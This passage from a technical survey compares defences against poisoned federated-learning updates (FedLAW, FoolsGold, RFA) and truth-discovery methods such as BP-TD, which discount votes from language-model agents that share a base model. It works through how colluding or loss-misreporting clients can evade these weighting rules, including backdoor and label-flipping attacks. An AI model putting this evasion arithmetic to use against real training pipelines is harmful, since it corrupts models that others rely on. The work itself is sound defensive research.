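If one model can serve all the hospitals, a hospital with unusual patients may send a gradient far from everyone else's and still have an ordinary loss, so its loss is no reason to discount it. Parsa and colleagues measured honest clients' losses on strongly skewed data with 40 per cent of clients malicious. The losses differed from their mean by an average of about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, compared with typical training losses of around 1.

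Distance has not disappeared from the method, however. For small α, the look-ahead loss is approximately

Σ a(k) · [f(k)(θ) − α·‖g(k)‖²] + (α/2) · ΣΣ a(j)·a(k)·‖g(j) − g(k)‖²

The last term penalises differences between the gradients of the clients that the server keeps. The hospital gets no credit for agreement if its gradient is at right angles to the group's. With α = 0.01 and gradients of length 1, a client that agrees fully with the group gains as much as it would from a loss 0.01 lower. The penalty is small but comparable to the measured differences in loss.

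The loss can also lower the hospital's weight. If the model has learned mainly from other patients, it will fit this hospital's data badly, and minimising the weighted loss favours clients whose data the model already fits. Once a client is excluded, it can become more likely to stay excluded, because the model stops learning from it and its score no longer includes any old weight. With 120 clients kept and β = 0.01, an excluded client would need a loss about 0.83 lower to overtake a kept client of average weight, if their gradients agreed equally well with the group's.

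### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Parsa and colleagues prove that the weights settle and that the model converges to a neighbourhood of an optimum, even under attack. The main assumptions are:

- Every client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The look-ahead loss is also smooth in the weights.
- The step size α is constant and below 1/L. The step size β shrinks to zero, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite.
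- Sampling noise is bounded, and so are the differences between honest clients' gradients and losses.
- Attackers may collude and know the whole system, but their gradients are no longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce by clipping. Their reported losses are not negative.
- The bias and variance of the combined gradient approach fixed limits, ζ² for the squared bias and σ² for the variance.

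For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the long-run average of the squared gradient length is then at most of order ζ² + σ². For strongly convex losses, the final expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most a similar amount plus a term for the variance of the honest gradients. Both bounds hold with a chosen high probability.

The result is therefore only as good as the bound on the bias, which comes from a second theorem. That theorem covers b attackers among n clients, with 2b + 2 ≤ n, when the server keeps exactly n − b clients at equal weights. Let H be the typical distance between an honest client's expected gradient and the honest mean. Even without the other sources of error, the bound on the bias is at least

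2√b · H + 2b·H/√(n − b)

With 80 attackers among 200 clients, the bound is about 32 times H. The theorem guarantees a useful direction only if the bound is smaller than the length of the honest mean gradient, which requires H to be below about 3 per cent of that length. Honest clients that each hold mostly one label almost certainly differ by more than that. For comparison, clipping alone keeps the error of a plain average below 0.8 times the length of the longest honest gradient.

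The theorem that bounds the bias assumes that the server has found the best possible weights, but the convergence theorem shows only that the weights reach a critical point. When t = 1/s, the allowed weightings are isolated points, one for each choice of s clients, and every isolated point counts as critical. Convergence therefore doesn't show whether the clients the server kept are honest.

### When a client misreports its loss

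The server cannot check a loss that a client computed on private data, so an attacker can report a low loss and send a harmful gradient. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) describes another method called FedLAW, in which the server chooses the weights by computing the loss on its own proxy data set. This avoids the problem but, like FLTrust, requires data on the server.

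Parsa and colleagues respond with several defences. The server can reject clients whose losses are suspiciously low, clip long gradients, and rely on the cap to limit each client's influence. If a client understates its loss only slightly, they rely on the agreement term in the score. A harmful gradient has to point away from the honest ones, so the attacker's lower agreement score offsets its gain from reporting a low loss. They add that any weight the attacker gains makes its disagreement more visible in the next round. But more weight also pulls the group's gradient toward the attacker's, which raises the attacker's agreement score.

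How much an attacker must understate its loss to match an honest client's weight depends on α, which multiplies the agreement term but not the loss. Suppose that 60 per cent of clients are honest and send a gradient of length 1, the attackers send its exact opposite, and all have equal weights. The group's gradient then has length 0.2, and the agreement term favours an honest client over an attacker by 0.4α. At α = 0.01, an attacker can cancel this advantage by understating its loss by 0.004, which no outlier test would detect. The understatement needed grows with the square of the gradients' length.

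A third theorem covers attackers that report false losses. An attacker cannot report a loss below zero, so lying improves its score by at most the penalty an honest client would receive for its true loss. The bound on the bias therefore grows with the average honest loss. With 80 attackers among 200 clients, α = 0.01 and an average loss of 1, this added term alone raises the bound above 100, so the bound offers little protection early in training.

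The experiment is more encouraging than the bound. On MNIST, 80 of 200 clients reversed their gradients, added a little noise, and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest mean. Their average weight still fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001. This took about 22 rounds when they reported the honest mean and about 28 when they reported one standard deviation less. The main experiments froze the weights after 20 rounds, which is sooner than either. A reversed gradient is also the easiest attack for the agreement term to detect, and Parsa and colleagues did not combine false losses with a subtler attack.

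### Accuracy under attack

The main experiments used 200 clients, with a small fully connected network for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The clients formed ten groups, one per label. Each example went to its label's group with probability 0.6 or 0.9 (the heterogeneity level) and otherwise to a random other group. Between 10 and 40 per cent of clients were malicious.

Parsa and colleagues concentrated the attackers in as few groups as possible. At 40 per cent, attackers filled four of the ten groups, so at level 0.9 the honest clients held only about 7 per cent of the examples for four of the labels. Even if a filter removed every attacker, the model would have few examples of those labels to learn from. But the honest groups were all the same size, so the tests did not include a rare honest client like the hospital.

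There were four main attacks, and the accuracy tests added a fifth:

- Label flipping replaced each digit label l with 9 − l, and did the same with the class numbers in CIFAR-10.
- The inverse-gradient attack reversed the sign of the gradient.
- The backdoor attack put a black square on training images and gave them random labels.
- In the double attack, half of the attackers reversed their gradients in the second round, and the other half added noise to the model parameters in the fifth.
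- LIE is the attack called ALIE in the tests of FLARE, which hides within the spread of the honest updates.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the hardest setting, level 0.9 with 40 per cent of clients malicious:

| Data set | Attack | FedLAW | Best other defence | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label flipping | 87.45 | 87.53 (Bulyan) | 56.11 |
| MNIST | Inverse gradient | 87.41 | 83.80 (Bulyan) | 10.00 |
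| MNIST | Backdoor | 87.88 | 81.45 (centred clipping) | 79.74 |
| MNIST | Double | 87.47 | 85.47 (Bulyan) | 68.28 |
| MNIST | LIE | 70.10 | 82.69 (centred clipping, bucketing) | 84.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 58.86 | 53.57 (Bulyan) | 41.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inverse gradient | 59.38 | 56.24 (Bulyan) | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 59.90 | 59.69 (RFA, bucketing) | 55.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Double | 59.98 | 59.02 (Bulyan) | 39.48 |
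| CIFAR-10 | LIE | 28.34 | 34.11 (centred clipping) | 33.04 |

Bulyan combines Krum's selection with a median, and bucketing averages clients in small groups before applying another rule. FedLAW was best or nearly best under the four main attacks, although its lead was often small. A defence was sometimes unnecessary when there were few attackers. For example, when 10 per cent of clients flipped labels on MNIST at level 0.6, FedAvg and FedLAW both reached about 92.6 per cent accuracy. The backdoor rows show only overall accuracy, not how often the trigger worked.

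The ranking reversed under LIE, with undefended FedAvg beating FedLAW in 20 of 24 settings across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This undermines the argument that attackers who stay close to honest gradients do little harm. On CIFAR-10 at level 0.6 with 40 per cent malicious clients, FedLAW's accuracy was 42 per cent under LIE and about 70 per cent under each of the other attacks.

None of the ten defences that Parsa and colleagues compared with FedLAW was a truth discovery method. The closest was RFA, which computes the geometric median, as FedTruth's loop does with g = 1/p and Euclidean distance. With 40 per cent inverse-gradient attackers at level 0.9, RFA fell to 10 per cent accuracy on both data sets. This version of FedTruth may be similarly vulnerable, but RFA ran only three passes per round. The result does not show how RobustFed or TDFL would perform.

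### Detecting the malicious clients

Parsa and colleagues counted a client as flagged if its final weight was at most 0.0001. The table gives recall, the share of malicious clients that FedLAW flagged, by heterogeneity level and share of malicious clients:

| Data set | Attack | 0.6, 10% | 0.6, 40% | 0.9, 10% | 0.9, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label flipping | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
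| MNIST | Inverse gradient | 0.930 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| MNIST | Backdoor | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Double | 0.707 | 0.874 | 0.697 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inverse gradient | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Double | 0.990 | 0.897 | 0.970 | 0.899 |

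These scores depend on giving the server the correct number of attackers in advance. Because s equalled the number of honest clients, FedLAW had to exclude at least as many clients as there were attackers, and the cap let it exclude at most ten more. Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean also received the true share of attackers, but the median and RFA did not need it. When the share is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and gradually reducing it, or choosing s by validation.

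FedLAW's detection was weakest under the double attack on MNIST. At level 0.6 with 10 per cent malicious clients, it flagged about 14 of the 20 attackers, along with six honest clients. Its detection accuracy was 0.94, but flagging nobody would have scored 0.90. The missed attackers did little damage, and the model reached 92.57 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.29 for FedAvg.

The detection results do not include LIE, the attack for which they would have been most informative. LIE attackers train on clean data and send updates close to the mean, so they can score well on both loss and agreement. If 80 attackers outscored the honest clients with the most unusual data, the server would exclude 80 honest clients instead of the attackers, who would then make up two-thirds of the remaining 120.

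## BP-TD, which discounts AI agents that share a base model

Sources that make the same mistakes can mislead a weighting method even if none of them is attacking it. Database researchers first studied this problem among websites that copy each other, and it now also arises among AI agents that share a base model.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to detect copying between sources using only their reports. An object usually has one true value and many possible false ones, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct value.

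To put numbers on this, suppose that an independent source errs with probability ε, that each object has n equally likely false values, and that a copier copies any given value with probability c. Each object that two sources both report on then multiplies the odds that one copies the other by a factor:

| The two sources give | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
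| The same false value | (cn + ε − cε) / ε | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

The last column uses the settings from the paper's test on real data, where one shared mistake counts for as much as 33 shared correct values. The contrast is weaker for multiple-choice questions. With only three wrong options, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by 12.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list where five computer scientists work:

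| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Source 1 gives the correct value in all five cases. Sources 4 and 5 copied Source 3, though Source 5 changed one value, so a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Sources 1 and 2 share three values, all true, while Sources 3 and 4 share all five, three of which are false.

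The method goes through the supporters of a value one at a time and multiplies each vote by the probability that the source did not copy it from a supporter already counted. The three votes for BEA then count as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24. This discount corrects the results for Dewitt and Halevy, where Sources 1 and 2 agree on the true value, but not for Carey, where UCI and AT&T have only one vote each and BEA still wins. The fuller version, Accu, also estimates each source's accuracy, and it selects UCI in the fourth round as its accuracy estimate for Source 1 rises.

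Detecting shared mistakes requires knowing which values are false, which the method must also estimate. Dong and colleagues alternate between the two estimates, and they warn that the discount must apply from the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies can win the first vote, and the copies then appear to share only true values. Their first round therefore allows for the possibility that each shared value is true or false.

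They tested the method on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting got 71 per cent of those 100 right. Estimating the bookstores' accuracy alone raised this to 79 per cent, detecting copying between bookstores alone raised it to 83 per cent, and doing both raised it to 87 per cent.

Partial copying is harder to detect. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers could not get one false value accepted if they copied a single ringleader on everything else. Six falsifiers were enough when they copied only half of their other values and chose the rest at random.

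### The updates in BP-TD

Language models often make the same mistakes without copying each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and more often if they share a developer or architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

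Berti-Equille, one of the three researchers behind the copy-detection method, designed BP-TD for AI agents that share a base model. The name stands for belief propagation and truth discovery, though the method actually uses a related technique called mean-field variational inference. BP-TD extends the one-coin Dawid–Skene model, in which each source has a single accuracy, by adding a decorrelation weight D(s) between 0 and 1. An agent in a group of six gets a weight of about 1/6, so the whole group has about one vote.

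BP-TD represents uncertainty about an agent's reliability r(s) with a Beta distribution defined by a count of successes α(s) and a count of failures β(s). It then alternates between two steps.

1. **Truth step.** For each possible answer j to question o, add up D(s) · e(s, j) over the agents that answered. If agent s gave answer j, e(s, j) is the expected value of ln r(s). If it gave another answer, e(s, j) is the expected value of ln(1 − r(s)), minus ln(k − 1), where k is the number of options. The total is the logarithm of q(o)[j], the probability that j is the truth, up to a constant.
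2. **Weight step.** Set α(s) to its starting value plus the sum of q(o)[v(s,o)], the probabilities of the answers that the agent gave. Set β(s) to its starting value plus the sum of 1 − q(o)[v(s,o)]. The estimated reliability is α(s) / (α(s) + β(s)).

The first truth step is a weighted vote. At the start, all agents have the same Beta distribution, so the difference between the two cases of e(s, j) is the same positive number κ for every agent. Each agent that gives answer j raises j's score by κ · D(s), and the answer whose supporters have the largest total D(s) wins. If every D(s) is 1, this is a majority vote. Estimated reliabilities can affect the answers only from the second pass on.

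Suppose six agents on one model answer A, while four agents on a second model and one on a third answer B. A majority vote picks A by six to five, but BP-TD picks B by two votes to one.

The weights correct the probability model without describing how the agents came to agree. Multiplying the likelihoods of six near-copies counts the same evidence six times, and raising each likelihood to the power 1/6 reduces the total to about one copy's worth. The weight step has no such discount, so a large group still gets full credit whenever it agrees with the estimated truth. The protection comes from reducing the group's influence on that estimate.

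### Three ways to find the groups

Berti-Equille compares three rules for setting D(s):

- Shared base model: D(s) is one divided by the number of agents on the same model. This requires knowing what each agent runs on, but not its answers.
- Raw agreement: for each pair of agents, take the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. D(s) is 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of other agents whose score with s reaches a threshold. It makes no difference whether the shared answers are right.
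- Shared errors: group the agents that give the same answers where the current estimated truth makes those answers look wrong, and repeat this on every pass. This is the closest to copy detection.

Shared mistakes are the best evidence of dependence if the truth is known, but the third rule has to identify them using its own estimate of the truth. When the dependent group is the majority, its answers become that estimate. Its members then seem to have no errors in common, so they aren't discounted and their answers continue to determine the estimate. The other two rules don't use the estimated truth, so a group can't avoid their discounts by being the majority.

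A test on ARC, a set of grade-school reasoning questions, confirmed this. Berti-Equille added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. Once they were the majority, the accuracy of ordinary voting collapsed. Grouping by base model kept accuracy at about 0.86 however many artificial agents there were, as long as they were labelled as one model. When they were labelled as different models, grouping by raw agreement still reached about 0.72. The shared-error rule stayed near 0.46.

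### Thirteen agents on five base models

The main experiment used 13 agents that differed in their prompts, personas and use of retrieved documents. Six ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen 2.5, and one each on Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2. The Llama agents, the largest group, were also the least accurate on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They were right 43 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 per cent for the Qwen agents and 61 to 63 per cent for the other three.

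The other benchmarks were ARC, SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on 100 to 160 questions per benchmark, averaged over 40 random test halves:

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.624 | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.847 |
| CRH | 0.558 | 0.969 | 0.570 | 0.849 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.551 | 0.840 |
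| BP-TD, no discount | 0.513 | 0.969 | 0.566 | 0.849 |
| BP-TD, by base model | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.879 |
| BP-TD, by raw agreement | 0.716 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.832 |
| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 0.823 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.905 |

BP-TD's gain over majority voting was statistically significant only on MMLU. On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, grouping by base model scored 0.707 against 0.674 for majority voting, a smaller but still significant gain.

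Dawid–Skene did worse than voting on MMLU because it followed the Llama agents. Its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8 per cent of the questions, and that answer was right only 47 per cent of the time. It ranked the six weakest agents as the most reliable, much as RobustFed did with label-flipping attackers. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.62 with the true one, compared with +0.94 for BP-TD. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on simulated agents with independent errors, so the dependence between the agents' errors caused its failure on MMLU.

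Nearly all of BP-TD's gain came from the discount rather than the loop. With agents grouped by base model, a single pass, which is just the weighted vote, scored 0.717 on MMLU, and the full loop scored 0.716. Without the discount, looping lowered accuracy from 0.624 to 0.513. The later passes add the reliability ranking, which is useful for choosing or auditing agents.

### When the discount removes good votes

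The same discount would hurt accuracy if the largest group were the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested this on 713 smaller pools drawn from the 13 agents, using each pool on all four benchmarks, for 2,852 cases in total. When the largest group in a random pool was not the most accurate, grouping by base model beat majority voting in 98 per cent of pools on MMLU and 87 per cent on ARC, with median gains of 10 and 4 percentage points. When the largest group was the most accurate, grouping did worse than majority voting in 84 per cent of random pools on MMLU and 77 per cent on ARC.

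This pattern did not extend to the other two benchmarks, where discounting made little difference (SciQ) or hurt in most pools of either kind (TruthfulQA). The change in vote shares may explain why. In the full pool, grouping by base model cuts the Llama agents from 46 to 20 per cent of the vote and the Qwen agents from 31 to 20, while the three agents that share a base model with no other agent go from 23 to 60 per cent. Those three were much better than the Llama agents on MMLU but no better on TruthfulQA, where they were right 44 to 56 per cent of the time. The discount's main effect on TruthfulQA was therefore to take votes from the Qwen agents.

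Adding ten noisy copies of the best Qwen agent had a similar effect. Majority voting on MMLU rose from 0.612 to 0.808, because the copies were mostly right, while BP-TD stayed between 0.71 and 0.72.

An operator without labels can't easily tell which case applies. Berti-Equille tried two statistics: how often the largest group's favourite answer matched that of the other agents, and how often BP-TD changed the majority's answer. Given one pool that the discount helped and one that it hurt, the statistics rank the two correctly with probabilities of 0.53 and 0.51 respectively over all benchmarks, hardly better than chance. Some other statistic might do better, but agreement alone looks the same whether the agents in a group are all right or all wrong.

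Agents with different base models can also make correlated errors, which a discount for shared base models misses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of AI judges correlate when they choose the better of two responses. With an average correlation ρ, n judges carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges on five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

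Grouping by base model would give each of those three a full vote. Raw agreement is also a poor measure of dependence, because judges that are right 92 per cent of the time agree mostly on correct answers. Strongly dependent judges can still give good results. A majority vote of the three was right 93 per cent of the time, more often than any other panel that Hossain and colleagues tested on the same data.

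Agents can also become dependent by talking to each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Agents that reflected alone for as many rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

### The value of a few labels

Berti-Equille used 20 questions with known answers to pick the single best agent, which then answered all the other questions. This approach was more accurate than every aggregation method on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, and on SciQ all the differences were tiny. On MMLU, the chosen agent scored 0.805, compared with 0.711 for BP-TD grouped by base model. Five questions with known answers were enough for this approach to beat that version of BP-TD on MMLU.

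This small number of labels is enough because the agents differ widely in accuracy. Out of 20 MMLU questions, a Qwen agent gets about 15 to 17 right and a Llama agent gets 9 or 10. Each of the four Qwen agents is more accurate than the combined answer. The advantage would shrink if the agents were equally good overall but had different strengths.

The same labels helped much less in other roles. Using ten of them to set BP-TD's agreement threshold gave an accuracy of 0.669 on MMLU, while an automatic rule that needs no labels gave 0.713. Tuning the threshold beat that rule only with about 40 labels or more. Fixing up to a fifth of the questions at their known answers and running the loop on the rest changed accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions by at most 0.001. With only 13 agents, each known answer adds one success or failure to an agent's record.

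Hossain and colleagues use 100 trusted, labelled examples to choose between a form of majority voting and a rule that discounts shared errors. On eight data sets about factual accuracy, their selector chose plain majority voting every time.

In federated learning, FLTrust's clean root data set has the same role as these labels. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) used only 50 examples for this data set. A server without such data can still look for clients that resemble each other too closely.

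### FoolsGold and similar clients

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed FoolsGold against an attacker who runs many client identities. These clients all push the model toward the same goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients with different data. FoolsGold therefore turns the usual rule around, and a client loses weight for being close to another client:

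1. Add up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which evens out the noise of single rounds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, using the output-layer parameters that matter most to the model's predictions.
3. Find each client's highest similarity to any other. If client i's highest value is below client j's, reduce the similarity that counts against i by the ratio of the two. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that happens to resemble an attacker.
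4. Subtract each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, and divide the results by the largest of them. Call the outcome a.
5. Set the client's weight to ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1.

With these settings, the last step gives no weight to a client whose value of a is below 0.38 and full weight to one whose value is above 0.62. FoolsGold can therefore remove all the weight from a group of similar clients, whereas BP-TD leaves a group of similar agents with about one vote.

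This works well against large groups of attackers. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. Two attackers who labelled 1s as 7s made the undefended model misread 96 per cent of the 1s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack even with 990 attackers. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with a version of Krum. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) suggests that FoolsGold can even increase a lone attacker's weight while reducing the weight of honest clients.

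Honest clients with similar data can also lose their weight. Suppose two hospitals treat the same kind of patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.8, while no other client's highest similarity exceeds 0.2. The hospitals' a is then at most 0.25, so both lose all their weight. Pardoning does not help, because their highest similarities are equal. When all clients have similar data, small differences in similarity can have the same effect. If one client's highest similarity is 0.90, two others with a similarity of 0.97 have an a of at most 0.3 and also lose all their weight.

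Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold on clients whose data came from the same distribution, and attacks still succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how much weight honest clients lost. But in a test on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the only attacker.

Clients may send similar updates because they have similar data or a common purpose, and the server can't always distinguish the two cases. In one experiment in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), each client held examples of only one digit, and four clients relabelled their 7s as 1s. Their updates formed a cluster right next to those of the honest clients who held real 1s.

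FoolsGold also did poorly in a later comparison, *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026). Its accuracy on MNIST was about 94 per cent with 40 per cent attackers, but fell below 77 per cent with 45 to 50 per cent attackers. Undefended FedAvg fell only to 81 per cent.

FoolsGold penalizes clients whose updates nearly match another client's, while rules that reward closeness to the consensus penalize clients whose updates are unusual. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) measured how much influence each hospital kept when nobody attacked. On heart-disease data, the Swiss hospital's updates differed from the others', so the coordinate-wise median left it with about half of its nominal share of influence, and a version weighted by data size left it with none.

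## How the weighting rule decides what colluding sources can do

The influence an unusual source keeps depends mainly on the function that turns its distance from the consensus into a weight. The table below compares that function, and the other choices that affect collusion, across the main methods so far. It also includes RFA (Robust Federated Aggregation), the geometric-median rule from *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019).

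| Method | Start | Distance | Source weight | Truth step | Extra filter | Assumed share of bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRH | Vote or average | Squared, absolute or 0/1 error | −ln(share of total loss) | Weighted mean, median or vote | None | No fixed limit |
| Iterative filtering | Plain average | Mean squared distance | 1/distance, or a falling straight line | Weighted mean | None | No fixed limit |
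| RobustFed+ | Median, which the mean then replaces | Euclidean | −ln(share of total distance) | Weighted mean | Drops reliabilities far from the median | Under half |
| FedTruth | FedAvg result or plain average | Operator's choice | −log p or 1/p, scaled to add up to 1 | Weighted mean | None | At most half |
| FedLAW | Current model and old weights | Training loss and gradient agreement | Learned, with a cap | Gradient step | Limit on the number of non-zero weights | Known number, under half |
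| BP-TD | Discounted vote | Probability that the answers are wrong | Log-odds of reliability times a group discount | Weighted vote | Discount for similar agents | No fixed limit |
| RFA | Any average of the updates | Euclidean | Data share/distance, with a floor on the distance | Weighted mean | None | Under half of the total weight |

TDFL uses CRH's weights too, but it clusters and clips the updates first.

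### How hard a source pulls

Most of these methods compute the estimated truth as a weighted mean. When the loop settles at a point x, the weighted differences cancel:

Σ w(s) · (v(s) − x) = 0

Each source pulls the estimate toward its own report with a strength equal to its weight times the distance between its report and the estimate. A source with a low weight can still do harm if it can increase that distance faster than its weight falls.

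| Source weight | Pull at distance d | Far from the estimate | Close to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | d | Grows without limit | Vanishes |
| −ln(d/T), where T is the total distance | d · ln(T/d) | Grows without limit for two or more colluders | Vanishes |
| 1/d | 1 | Stays constant | Stays constant |
| 1/d² | 1/d | Fades | Grows without limit |

The logarithmic rule gives a lone attacker who sends a distant update almost no weight, but colluders can keep theirs. Suppose m colluders send the same distant update. Together they account for nearly all of the total distance, so each has a share of about 1/m and a weight of about ln m. Moving farther away does not reduce this weight, so each colluder's pull, d · ln m, grows in proportion to its distance d.

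For a lone attacker, ln m is zero, so we need the exact formula. If the other sources' distances add up to h, the attacker's pull is d · ln(1 + h/d), which never exceeds h. This limit no longer holds with a second colluder, because each of the two accounts for only about half of the total distance.

Iterative filtering weights each source by the reciprocal of its squared distance from the estimate. This rule has the opposite weakness, because a source very close to the estimate can outweigh all the others, as in the attack on the sensor network.

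### Three honest clients and two colluders

A small calculation shows what these differences do to the estimate. Three honest clients send 0 for some parameter, two colluders send R, and the loop starts from the plain mean, 0.4R. The table gives the estimate after each number of passes, as a multiple of R:

| Source weight | Start | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
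| Equal | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| −ln(share), Euclidean distance | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| R² − squared distance | 0.400 | 0.337 | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| −ln(share), squared distance | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 1/distance | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.229 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 1/squared distance | 0.400 | 0.229 | 0.055 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |

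With logarithmic weights and Euclidean distance, the loop settles at an error of R/4, where each honest client has exactly twice the weight of a colluder. This case is the counterexample to the resilience theorem that Ebron and colleagues state for FedTruth. Using squared distance instead, as CRH does for numerical data, reduces the error to 0.076R, but the error still grows in proportion to R.

The linear weights of De Kerchove and Van Dooren do no better. Even with the constant set to R², the smallest value that keeps every weight nonnegative, the estimate settles at 0.2R.

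With inverse-distance weighting, each pass multiplies the ratio of the colluders' total weight to the honest clients' total weight by 2/3, so the estimate tends to 0 whatever R is. If the estimate is uR, the two colluders have total weight 2/(1 − u) and the three honest clients have 3/u, leaving out the common factor 1/R. The ratio is therefore 2/3 of u/(1 − u), which was the ratio on the previous pass.

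Inverse squared distance converges faster because each pass squares the odds before multiplying them by 2/3. But squaring also makes the result depend on the starting point. The loop converges to 0 if it starts below 0.6R and to R if it starts above.

The colluders can also exploit this rule by sending different values. Suppose one sends R and the other sends 0.24R, which is very close to the starting estimate, the plain mean of 0.248R. Inverse squared distance gives the second colluder over 99 per cent of the weight on the first pass, and the loop settles at 0.24R. Inverse distance also favours the second colluder at first, but the estimate falls to 0.14R after five passes and continues toward 0. It does not settle at 0.24R because the three honest clients pull toward 0 with a strength of 1 each, while the colluders can resist with a combined strength of at most 2.

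Logarithmic weights succeed against a single outlier. With nine honest clients at 0 and one attacker at R, the estimate falls from 0.1R to 0.026R, 0.006R and 0.001R in three passes. With two colluders, the estimate settles at 0.058R among ten clients and at 0.0024R among a hundred. These errors are small fractions of R, but they still grow in proportion to it.

Starting from the median does not fix this weakness. In the five-client example, the median is 0 and the honest clients would have infinite weight, so the estimate would stay at 0. But if the honest updates were each R/100 from the starting point, the first pass would already move the estimate to about 0.08R.

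These figures assume identical honest updates and no clipping. When honest updates differ, even a good rule returns a point among or near them, not exactly their mean. If the server clips long updates first, as TDFL does, R can't grow without limit, so the error of the logarithmic rule stays bounded, which TDFL's weights alone don't ensure.

### Inverse distance gives the geometric median

The inverse-distance loop is much older than truth discovery. It is Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the reports. Nguyen and colleagues print its update next to their own inverse-variance update, which differs only in squaring the distance.

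*The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) derives the algorithm by setting the gradient of the summed distances to zero:

Σ (x − v(s)) / ‖x − v(s)‖ = 0

Each term is a vector of length 1, so every source pulls on the estimate equally. Solving for the x in the numerators gives the weighted mean with weights 1/‖x − v(s)‖. These weights depend on x, so the algorithm repeats the calculation. Every pass that moves the estimate lowers the sum of distances.

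The sum of distances is convex and has only one minimum unless all the reports lie on a line. This is an advantage over CRH's objective, which led the loop to give almost all the weight to one of the two thermometers. With their readings of 20 and 22 degrees, the inverse-distance loop would stay wherever it starts between them, because every point there has the same sum of distances.

*On the Robust PCA and Weiszfeld's Algorithm* (2019) explains that Weiszfeld's original algorithm fails if an estimate lands exactly on a report, because the distance is then zero and the weight infinite. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) cites a proof by Kuhn that the algorithm converges to the geometric median from all but countably many starting points. In practice, programmers put a lower limit on the distance. *RoPoLL* (2026) does this when it combines scores from several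 language models acting as judges.

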